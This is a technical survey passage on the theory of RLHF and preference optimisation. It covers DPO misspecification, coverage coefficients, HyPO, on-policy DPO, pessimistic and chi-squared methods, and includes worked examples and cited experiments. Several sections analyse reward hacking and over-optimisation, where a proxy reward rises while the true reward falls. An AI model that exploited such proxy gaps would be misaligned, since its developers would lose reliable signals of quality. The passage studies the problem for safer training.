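The reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 1.01, so B is nearly as good as C. The proxy scores are 0, 0.01 and 1, which rank the responses correctly but rate B nearly as low as A. The model has one adjustable number, or *logit*, for each response, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient of the RLHF objective with β = 0.2 and a step size of 1.

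| Steps | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.901 |
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.780 | 0.115 | 0.123 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.614 | 0.266 | 0.272 | 0.883 |
| 11 | 0.097 | 0.350 | 0.553 | 0.557 | 0.909 |
| converged | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.940 | 0.941 | 1.003 |

The true reward falls from the first step until the sixth and doesn't pass the reference level until the eleventh. The proxy reward rises throughout, so the trainer sees no sign of the drop. The converged policy still beats the reference, as Theorem 1 guarantees.

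This happens because, at the reference policy, the softmax gradient moves each response's logit by its probability times the difference between its proxy reward and the average. A and B score 0.108 and 0.098 below the average of 0.108. But B is eight times as likely as A, so its logit falls by 0.078 while A's falls by only 0.011. B therefore loses probability to both C and A, the worst response. A smaller step size doesn't help, because the true reward falls from the start of the gradient's path.

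If each logit moved in proportion to the proxy reward, without the probability factor, every checkpoint would be a tilted policy and the covariance proof would cover it. An exact *natural gradient* method, which measures steps by how much they change the policy's probabilities, has this property when the model can set each response's probability separately. Large language models use the same weights for all responses, so even with this method, their checkpoints may not be tilted policies.

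The sizes of the reward gaps also matter during training. *RRC* (2026) shows that the relative sizes of policy-gradient updates for a group of sampled responses depend on the gaps between their normalised scores. A proxy gives the same updates as the true reward only if its gaps are proportional to the true ones. If the example's proxy gaps were proportional, a small enough first step would raise the true reward.

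*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues that separates these cases. Two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. The paper gives a guarantee for a set containing only the optimum and the reference. If the reward model ranks responses correctly, the guarantee extends to every tilted policy on the path between them, but the checkpoints in the table lie off that path.

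Training can also be too slow to reach the guaranteed improvement. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the proxy reward over the initial policy's responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

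A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, so that reward variance is low. For policies with a separate logit for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate reward model in their theorem has an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of responses. A reward model has that accuracy if it correctly orders only the pairs that include one particular response, which can be enough for faster training if that response is a good one. The theory assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, but reward variance affected training speed in the same way in experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

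### When the model cannot represent the tilted policy

Theorem 1 assumes that the optimal policy can set the probability of each response freely. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response may also change others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO's policy worse than the reference policy, even with unlimited, error-free Bradley–Terry data.

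Among the implicit rewards that the model can express, DPO provably finds the closest match to the true reward, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the model can express the true reward, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise, the policy it reaches depends on which pairs the developers happened to compare most.

The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 it matches the uniform reference policy, which has an expected reward of 1. The model can only make A more likely relative to C by increasing θ, which makes B, the best response, less likely.

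Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and β is 2. The true reward gap between them is 1, and DPO matches it by setting θ to about 0.5. The policy then gives A 51% of the time, B 19% and C 31%, and its true reward falls to 0.88. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B instead, DPO would set θ to about −0.25, and the policy's true reward would be 1.09. The data include every pair and no policy can have a coverage coefficient above 3, so poor coverage does not explain the drop to 0.88.

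Standard RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate. It first scores all three responses and then searches for the best θ. It can always keep θ = 0, which has no penalty. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF can't lower the true reward, whatever the class of policies. But this argument requires accurate scores, not just a correct ranking.

Theorem 1 can fail for a restricted model, even at full convergence and with a perfect ranking. The true and proxy rewards from the checkpoint example show this when the reference is uniform and the model can only raise or lower the probabilities of A and C together. The proxy gives A and C an average reward of 0.5 and B only 0.01, so RLHF shifts probability away from B. At β = 0.2, the exact optimum outputs B 4% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.67 to 0.53.

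Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A constraint limits the offsets to the part of the reward that doesn't affect the best small change to the model. In the example, an offset of 1.5 for both A and B lets the implicit reward fit every pair exactly with θ = −0.25, whichever pairs are most common. They prove that, for large β, AuxDPO's optimum is close to that of RLHF with an accurate reward.

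They tested both methods on three models. *In-domain* models trained on part of the test dataset, while *out-of-domain* models trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, with DPO first and AuxDPO second. Accuracy is how often the model favoured the correct or preferred response over the other.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | MMLU-Pro, out-of-domain | RewardBench 2, in-domain | RewardBench 2, out-of-domain |
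|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.14 / 63.26 | 8.16 / 14.28 | 56.01 / 66.72 | 14.31 / 32.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.58 / 45.83 | 6.25 / 12.52 | 77.21 / 86.37 | 14.11 / 43.27 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.12 / 61.78 | 11.34 / 22.22 | 55.10 / 65.31 | −8.16 / 18.36 |

DPO made the smallest model worse than its base policy on out-of-domain RewardBench 2, while AuxDPO improved it. In a separate test, the 8B model wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions after training on UltraFeedback. DPO raised its overall score from 25.4% to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. However, DPO lowered the score in five of the ten subjects listed, including history (38.1% to 32.6%) and law (27.3% to 23.6%). These drops fit the theory, but limited model capacity may not have caused them, because moving from general preference data to exam questions could also hurt performance.

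### Beating a bad reference policy

A policy can beat the reference and still usually give the worse answer. For any two responses, the tilt formula gives

log(π_β(better)/π_β(worse)) = log(π_ref(better)/π_ref(worse)) + reward gap/β.

Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two responses only 1% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5. The log-ratio rises from −4.6 to −2.6, so the optimal policy gives the better response 7% of the time. This is still a small minority, and the policy would give the better response more often than the worse one only if β were below about 0.22.

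Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this formula in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* to argue that DPO and RLHF have the same goal only when the RLHF optimum favours the preferred response in every pair. When the reference policy is too biased to meet this condition, they say, DPO can reduce its loss by improving on the reference while still favouring the worse response.

The formula is correct, and they acknowledge that RLHF's optimum does the same. Their proof that the two methods then diverge is less convincing, because it uses a loss that leaves out the worse response's wins. DPO can always lower that loss by widening the gap between the two responses, so the same argument would show a divergence even from a good reference policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response in the example wins 27% of comparisons. If the loss includes those wins, DPO settles at the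 same 7% as RLHF, provided the model can represent that policy. If each pair appears only once in the data, DPO can overshoot the RLHF optimum, whether or not the reference policy is good.

Yang and colleagues report that the RLHF optimum would fail to favour the preferred response in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure probably overstates how often the model favours worse content. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, so a longer answer can be much less probable even when the model does not disfavour its content. The reference log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69, while the average reward correction is only 0.20. At β = 0.1, that correction implies a reward gap of 0.02, and under the Bradley–Terry model people would choose the two responses almost equally often. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the scale of the reward scores.

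Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), requires the preferred response to gain an extra margin over the other. The margin is γ × (1/π_ref(preferred) + 1/π_ref(rejected)), so it is larger for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. They prove that with a large enough γ, CPO's optimum favours the preferred response in every pair in the dataset. This includes mislabelled pairs, where the policy would favour the wrong response. The formula also can't apply literally to long responses. If every token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.5, then 1/π_ref is about 10⁶⁰. They set γ to 0.25 in their experiments, so they presumably used a rescaled probability.

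CPO did perform well in practice. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, the model won 19.2% of comparisons before preference training, 28.9% after DPO and 32.6% after CPO. Yang and colleagues then deliberately weakened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. When training started from these weakened models, DPO's length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The results don't include scores for the weakened reference policies, so they show that CPO recovered better than DPO but not how much either method improved on its starting point.

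## Direct preference optimisation when the data leave responses out

The proof that a correct ranking is enough assumes that every pair of responses can appear in the comparisons, but real datasets contain only a few responses to each prompt. Missing responses are a particular problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO) because its loss does not directly limit their probability. RLHF with a separate reward model needs less coverage in theory, though the coefficient in its guarantee can still be very large. Collecting new comparisons between the current model's responses can improve coverage during training, provided the first batch is large enough.

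### From the exact optimum to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the tilt formula for the optimal policy π_β, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel. This leaves a prediction that depends only on the policy and the reference:

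P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

The DPO loss is the average of −log P over the recorded choices. Minimising it fits a reward and finds the optimal policy for that reward together, without sampling from the model. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The push is stronger when the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), ranks the pair wrongly.

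The cancellation removes Z(x), which is hard to compute but is also the only term that involves every possible response. Without it, the loss depends only on probability ratios within the recorded pairs. Suppose the data compare only responses A and B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has the same loss as one that gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, because A is twice as likely as B in both. The RLHF objective distinguishes these policies because it averages the KL penalty over each policy's own responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes the same problem for good responses, where the loss contains no explicit signal to make them more likely if no comparison includes them.

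### A nearly perfect fit with an infinite penalty

Song and colleagues build a counterexample from this weakness. The reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives response C. For example, suppose the true rewards of A and B are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The RLHF optimum then gives A more than 99.99% of the time and never gives C.

Lowering the implicit rewards of A and B by 0.1 each leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the DPO loss is still at its minimum. But both probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1/0.1), or about 0.37, and the other 63% of the probability goes to C. The reference never gives C, so the KL divergence from the reference is now infinite and the regularised objective J is minus infinity.

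The formal result, Proposition 4.1, holds even under a stricter accuracy condition than the DPO loss can enforce. This condition requires the implicit reward itself, not just differences in it, to have a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference policy's responses. The policy above meets the condition with ε = 0.01. The same construction gives C a share of 1 − e^(−√ε/β), which grows as β falls. A policy that only has to minimise the loss can give C any share below 100%.

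The proposition shows that *some* policy consistent with the data has an objective of minus infinity. The RLHF optimum fits the same data equally well, and the proposition does not show which of the two DPO training would reach. It also doesn't show that the true reward must collapse. Song and colleagues assume bounded rewards, so the infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term. In the example, the reference policy's average reward is 0.5, and the new policy's is 0.37 plus 0.63 times C's true reward. The new policy beats the reference if C's true reward is above 0.21 and does worse if it is below, but J is minus infinity in both cases.

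A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL from the reference is never infinite. An appendix to the paper gives a version that does not require any response to have zero probability. Suppose the reference gives C once in 10,000 responses and the implicit reward overestimates C by 10. The mean squared error is only 0.01 because C is so rare, but at β = 0.1 the policy gives C almost every time. Song and colleagues also prove an equivalent of Proposition 4.1 for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method that uses a squared-error loss.

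### Two guarantees with different coverage requirements

Song and colleagues then prove a positive result for each method. Both theorems bound the gap in J between the best policy and the learned one, where J is computed with the true reward.

| | DPO (Theorem 4.1) | Online RLHF (Theorem 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy | Any policy whose implicit reward is accurate on the data | The exact optimum for the learned reward |
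| Limit on the learned reward | None | Between −R′ and R′ |
| Coverage required | Every policy | Policies within a KL distance of 2R′/β |
| Bound on the gap | Order of C_glo × √ε | Order of C_loc × √ε |

Here ε is the mean squared error of the implicit or learned reward over the reference policy's responses, and C_glo and C_loc are the global and local coverage coefficients. "Online" means sampling responses from the current policy during training, although the reward model is still learned from a fixed set of comparisons.

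The two proofs follow the same steps. The learned policy is optimal for its own reward, so it can fall short of the best policy only if the reward errors differ between the two policies' responses. The data limit those errors on the reference policy's responses, and the coverage coefficient limits how much larger they can be elsewhere. In RLHF, Lemma 4.1 also limits how far the learned policy can move from the reference policy. Moving away can raise the learned reward by at most 2R′, so an optimal policy's KL penalty is at most 2R′ and its KL is at most 2R′/β. DPO has no equivalent lemma because its implicit reward is a log-probability ratio with no natural upper limit.

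These bounds guarantee an improvement on the reference only if they are smaller than the gap between the best policy and the reference. With just A and B in the example, that gap is 0.43. No policy can give either response more than twice as often as the reference does, so C_glo is 2. With ε = 0.01, the proof gives a bound of 0.28, so DPO is guaranteed to beat the reference. If the reference also gives C once in a million responses, C_glo rises to a million and the bound to about 141,000, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

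One advantage of Theorem 4.1 is that it applies to any DPO checkpoint whose implicit reward is accurate, whether or not training has converged, because every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Theorem 4.2 assumes the exact optimum. Its proof still works for an RLHF checkpoint within the required KL distance, but the bound grows by however much the checkpoint falls short of the maximum of the proxy objective.

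Full coverage does not guarantee accuracy. In Gopalan and colleagues' example of misspecification, the data include every pair, but the model cannot represent the true reward.

### How large the local coefficient can be

The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, so the RLHF bound is never worse for the same ε. But when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. A policy that far from the reference could respond to every sample with a response that the reference gives about twice in a billion samples.

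Song and colleagues show that the ratio can be even larger, reaching about e^(KL/p), if the policy gives the rare response with probability p below 1. At a KL of 20 and p = 0.1, this is e^200, or about 10⁸⁷. Long responses often have reference probabilities small enough to produce such a ratio.

A policy with a finite KL from the reference can still have a much lower true reward. In the earlier example of a model with rare bad outputs, the RLHF optimum raises their share from 1% to 60%, which makes it much worse than the reference. Its KL from the reference is only about 2, well below the limit of 10 that a bounded reward of that size guarantees.

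The exact optimum can't reach the most extreme probability ratios that the KL limit allows. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 0.1, the largest possible ratio is about 22,000. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover every possible optimum to some degree.

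They use this fact to show that RLHF can use its fitted reward model as is, without the penalties for uncertainty that earlier methods added. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best J grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. But the bound includes a factor of (6/β)e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. Song and colleagues had conjectured that data covering only the best policy would not be enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. The result of Wu and colleagues does not settle this, because it requires coverage of the reference policy instead.

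DPO is not always at a disadvantage. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods when rewards and log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features. With n comparisons, the statistical error in J scales as √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF has an additional error that more data do not remove, while changing β can reduce DPO's additional error. Coverage here means that the data vary along every feature, which is much easier to achieve than including every response.

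### Where the probability goes during DPO training

In the three-response counterexample, nothing connects C to the responses in the data. If the model has shared features, the data can sometimes indicate whether C is good. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which B lies halfway between A and C. The true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 5.5 and 10, after correcting the printed example, which swaps the two reward coefficients and would make C the worst response. The reference is uniform, and the data compare only A and B. The comparisons show that B's reward is 4.5 higher than A's, and the linear model implies that C's is higher than B's by the same amount. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives C 99% of the time. The probability of B falls from 33% to 1%, even though people preferred B in most of the comparisons.

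They also simulated both situations. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the 10,000 comparisons included only the first 50 responses. DPO and online RL both correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data. In the second, the model treated each of 500 responses separately, and the comparisons included only half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about which of those responses were good.

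Similar shifts occur in real language models. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses gradually declined during DPO training, so other responses must have gained probability. The paper interprets this as a shift towards irrelevant or inconsistent text, but the decline could also reflect successful generalisation, as in the linear example.

### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

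Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which restores the missing penalty. It adds to the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons λ times the KL divergence from the reference, estimated from responses that the current policy generates. These responses do not have to be labelled, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor new human judgements. If the added penalty keeps the KL below 2R′/β, DPO has the same form of guarantee as RLHF, which uses the local coefficient instead of the global one.

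The experiment compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, using three random seeds for each method. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 posts.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

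HyPO wins more often and stays closer to the reference at both sizes. The theory predicts the lower KL but does not quantitatively explain the higher win rate. Even a KL of 49 allows a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of e^(−49), so the local coefficient could still be extremely large. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still performs worse than PPO, which suggests that coverage does not account for all of online RLHF's advantage.

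A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and included the reference policy's scores. On MT-Bench, which rates answers in two-turn conversations out of 10, the model scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO avoided DPO's drop in score on this benchmark but did not improve on the reference. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. HyPO also had a length penalty in this test, so the KL term may not be the only reason it outscored DPO. Generating fresh responses increased training time from 3 to 18 hours per epoch.

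Other methods, such as a chi-squared variant of DPO, keep the data fixed and make the loss more conservative. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives another, whose bound depends only on how well the data cover the comparator policy.

### Collecting new comparisons from the current model

HyPO limits the probability that the policy gives to responses missing from the data, but it does not learn whether those responses are good. On-policy DPO collects that information. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a person or scoring model chooses between them, and the trainer minimises the DPO loss on the new batch. The reference policy in the loss is always the original model.

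Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse this procedure in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (ICML 2026). Their target policy is the RLHF optimum for the true reward. Their central idea, which they call the *coverage improvement principle*, is that a large enough batch brings the next policy closer to the target. That policy's responses then resemble the target's more closely, which makes the next batch more informative.

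The proof applies to linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(θ · φ(x, y)).

Each response has a fixed list of d features φ, and training adjusts only the weights θ. The proof assumes that some choice of θ reproduces the target policy exactly, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward, and that the target's responses vary along every feature. The coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under the target and under the policy that generates the data. C(r) is the largest value of this coefficient when the data-generating policy's weights are within a distance r of the target's. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is at most e^(2r).

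Up to constant and logarithmic factors, a batch of n comparisons from a policy at distance r produces a new policy within distance √(C(r)/n). The table applies this formula repeatedly, using the worst case C(r) = e^(2r) and a starting distance of 5.

| Round | Distance with batches of 10,000 | Distance with batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 0.044 | no guarantee |
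| 3 | 0.0105 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 0.0101 | no guarantee |

With the larger batches, coverage improves so quickly that the third round is almost as informative as sampling from the target. After that, only the batch size limits the accuracy. With the smaller batches, the bound after one round is larger than the starting distance, so it can't show that the policy has improved. The theorem therefore requires every batch to be at least on the order of C(R), where R is the largest distance the original policy could be from the target.

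Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(C(R)/n) if all n comparisons come from the original policy. In the example, 40,000 such comparisons leave an error of about 0.74, while four on-policy rounds with the same total number of comparisons reduce it to 0.01. To reach an error of ε, offline learning needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons. On-policy learning needs about C(R) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of R/ε.

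On-policy sampling can still require a very large first batch. If the original policy almost never gives the responses that the target favours, C(R) can grow exponentially with R, and the first batch has to be correspondingly large. The table also omits constants that, with ten features and β = 1/R, multiply the required batch size by at least 280,000. The theorem explains why on-policy data can help, but it is not enough to guarantee the outcome of a real training run.

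The result implies a version of policy improvement. By Dymetman's identity, a policy's shortfall in J is β times its KL from the target, and under this model the KL is at most the squared distance. The policy at the end of a round therefore has a higher J than the reference once its squared distance falls below the reference's KL from the target, which can happen well before the last round. The result does not cover checkpoints within a round, because it requires each round to minimise its loss exactly. It also does not guarantee that the true reward rises in every round, since only the bound on the distance is certain to shrink.

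Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen to vary as widely as possible across the features. The number of comparisons needed then no longer depends on coverage, and two rounds are enough. This works because people label responses that the model would rarely produce. However, choosing the fixed set requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which is a problem for a large language model whose features change during training.

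Wu and colleagues study a simpler mixture, with one response from the current policy and the other from the reference. They prove that the total shortfall in J over T rounds grows only logarithmically with T, again without any bonus for exploring uncertain responses. The bound includes a factor of e^(1/β). In simulations with six responses and β = 1, this method learned at nearly the same rate as methods with a bonus, though its total shortfall was slightly higher.

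### On-policy results and their limits

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model to label the comparisons. On-policy DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO over five rounds. Offline DPO, which reused the first round's data for five epochs, stopped improving early and then got worse.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The original model scored 32.0%, and offline DPO reached 41.3% after three epochs.

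| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | not run | not run |
| REBEL | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with reward calibration | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

REBEL trains the policy to match differences in a reward model's scores. After every round, it replaces the reference with the latest policy, which gradually undoes the KL penalty. The calibrated version subtracts the reward that earlier rounds built into the policy. It keeps improving, which fits this explanation, but REBEL's decline of 0.9 points after round 3 is small enough that it could be noise.

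*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes the gains as "stable, monotonic" in its preprint abstract but only as "stable" in its ICML abstract. The weaker wording fits the theorem better. In these experiments, a reward model also supplied the labels, so the "true reward" in the theorem is that model's score. Fresh samples can bring the policy closer to the reward model's preferences, but they can't correct errors in its labels.

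Repeated sampling can also fail when no single reward explains people's choices. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum then depends on how often each response is sampled for comparison, even with unlimited data and full coverage. The paper mainly studies IPO, whose optimum depends on each response's average chance of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution.

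In the earlier example, A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. If the comparisons sample all three responses equally, B gets the highest score, 0.66 against 0.51 for A. If 98% of the samples are A, A gets the highest score, 0.500 against 0.495 for B. Sampling more of the responses that people prefer can therefore correct the ranking. But when preferences have a consistent order, it can also reduce the policy's diversity by concentrating it on a few top responses.

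The effect can build up when each round's policy generates the next round's samples and also serves as that round's reference. Chen, He and colleagues prove that some settings then make the policy collapse onto a few responses. If preferences are circular, the policy can instead oscillate indefinitely, because favouring one response makes the response that beats it more attractive in the next round. They find similar behaviour for DPO and identify settings that guarantee convergence. Kim and colleagues rule out both collapse and oscillation by assuming Bradley–Terry preferences and keeping the original reference throughout.

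## Chi-squared preference optimisation and guarantees relative to covered policies

On-policy methods fill gaps in the data by collecting more comparisons. With a fixed dataset, a method can instead discount high scores for responses that the data barely cover, which theorists call *pessimism*. The resulting guarantees compare the learned policy with every policy the data cover well. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, the reference is one of these, so the learned policy can be at most slightly worse than it. To guarantee strict improvement, the data must also cover a policy that beats the reference by more than the statistical error.

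### Judging a policy by its worst plausible reward

A pessimistic method scores each policy by the lowest average reward it could have under any reward function consistent with the data. Suppose the data place the reward of response A between 0.5 and 0.6. Response B appears in only a few comparisons, so its reward could be between 0.3 and 0.9. An ordinary reward model uses the midpoints, 0.55 and 0.6, and ranks B higher, while a pessimistic method uses the lower bounds, 0.5 and 0.3, and ranks A higher.

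The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past actions. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a common form in which a critic computes a pessimistic value for the current policy and an actor changes the policy to raise that value.

Pessimism alone does not guarantee a policy at least as good as the reference. Suppose the reference always answers A, and a small dataset is consistent with two reward functions. The first gives A a reward of 0.5 and B 0.3, and the second gives A 0.2 and B 0.3. The worst-case reward is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so a pessimistic method switches to B. If the first function is the true one, switching lowers the reward by 0.2.

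*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2022) avoids this by scoring each policy relative to the reference. In the example, B scores −0.2 under one function and 0.1 under the other, while A, the reference, scores 0 under both. The method chooses the policy with the better worst case, so it keeps A.

Their method, ATAC, has a critic that looks for the function f that minimises

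(gain of the policy over the reference, according to f) + λ × (misfit between f and the data).

The policy's score is the first term, evaluated at the f the critic chooses. The true function has no misfit, so its total is the true gain. The critic's minimum can't be higher than this, and misfit is never negative, so the score is at most the true gain. The reference gains nothing over itself under any f, so its score is 0. The highest-scoring policy therefore scores at least 0, so its true gain is also at least 0.

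This argument works for any λ, including λ = 0, where the recorded rewards don't affect the critic and the method imitates the reference. It requires that the critic can represent the true function, that the actor can represent the reference, and that the method solves the problem exactly. With N samples, the learned policy can be worse than the reference by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, plus a term proportional to λ/N and any optimisation error.

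The finite-sample guarantee applies to a random mixture of all the policies produced during training, so it does not cover the last checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested the last policy and the best of nine saved checkpoints on 24 datasets of simulated robot tasks. On 14 datasets, the last policy beat the policy that collected the data, and the best checkpoint did so on 16. Neither beat it on any of the eight datasets labelled "human" or "cloned". On one of these, the score fell from 86.1 to 0.1 for the last policy. The idealised method is therefore "no worse by construction", but the neural-network version can still do much worse than the policy that collected the data.

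In *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) apply relative pessimism to language models. Scoring relative to the reference suits preference data, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Earlier methods needed a lower limit on the reward of every response, which is hard to compute for a neural network. This critic only has to underestimate the policy's average reward, and DPO's substitution removes the need for a separate reward network. They prove that the method approaches an optimal policy if the data cover one, but the guarantee is again for a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

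### Why a KL penalty is too weak

RLHF already has a KL penalty to keep the policy near the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty does not match the way reward errors grow. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(C × mean squared error under π_ref),

where C is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. This is a milder coverage coefficient than the largest ratio. It equals 1 for the reference and 1/p for a policy that always gives a response with reference probability p.

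C is also 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence from the reference, so penalising that divergence limits how much the reward error can grow. Like the largest ratio, C can become very large while the KL stays small. Suppose a policy gives one rare response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. If the reference gives that response once in 10,000 samples, the KL is 3.9 and C is 2,500. If the reference gives it once in a million, C rises to 250,000 but the KL rises only to 6.2.

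Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. With 1,000 comparisons, the reference probabilities and true rewards are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Wrong reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

About 14% of such datasets contain neither B nor C. For these datasets, the wrong reward model fits the data as well as the true one, so training may select it. At β = 0.05, the optimal KL-penalised policy for the wrong model gives response C 96% of the time. Its true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. If the objective also includes a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, the optimal policy gives A more than 99% of the time and C 0.5% of the time, and its true reward is 0.50.

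A larger β would fix this problem for the KL policy, which earns 0.47 at β = 0.15. But Huang and colleagues also construct an example with two prompts in which a large β prevents the policy from learning enough. In that example, no choice of β lets DPO's error shrink faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, while their method achieves 1/√n. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million halves the first rate and divides the second by about 32.

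### Changing one function in DPO

The logarithm in DPO's implicit reward comes from the KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty would replace it with the ratio π/π_ref itself. However, the chi-squared optimum can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and DPO's derivation fails for those responses. Huang and colleagues therefore use both penalties, which gives the link function

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

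Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces β log z with βφ(z) in the DPO loss. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to [−2R, 2R], where the true reward lies between 0 and R.

Increasing the implicit reward by a fixed amount multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor under DPO, but under χPO it adds a roughly fixed amount once the ratio is large. For rewards between 0 and 1, χPO therefore lowers the largest possible ratio at the optimum from e^(1/β) to 1 + 1/β, or from about 22,000 to 11 at β = 0.1.

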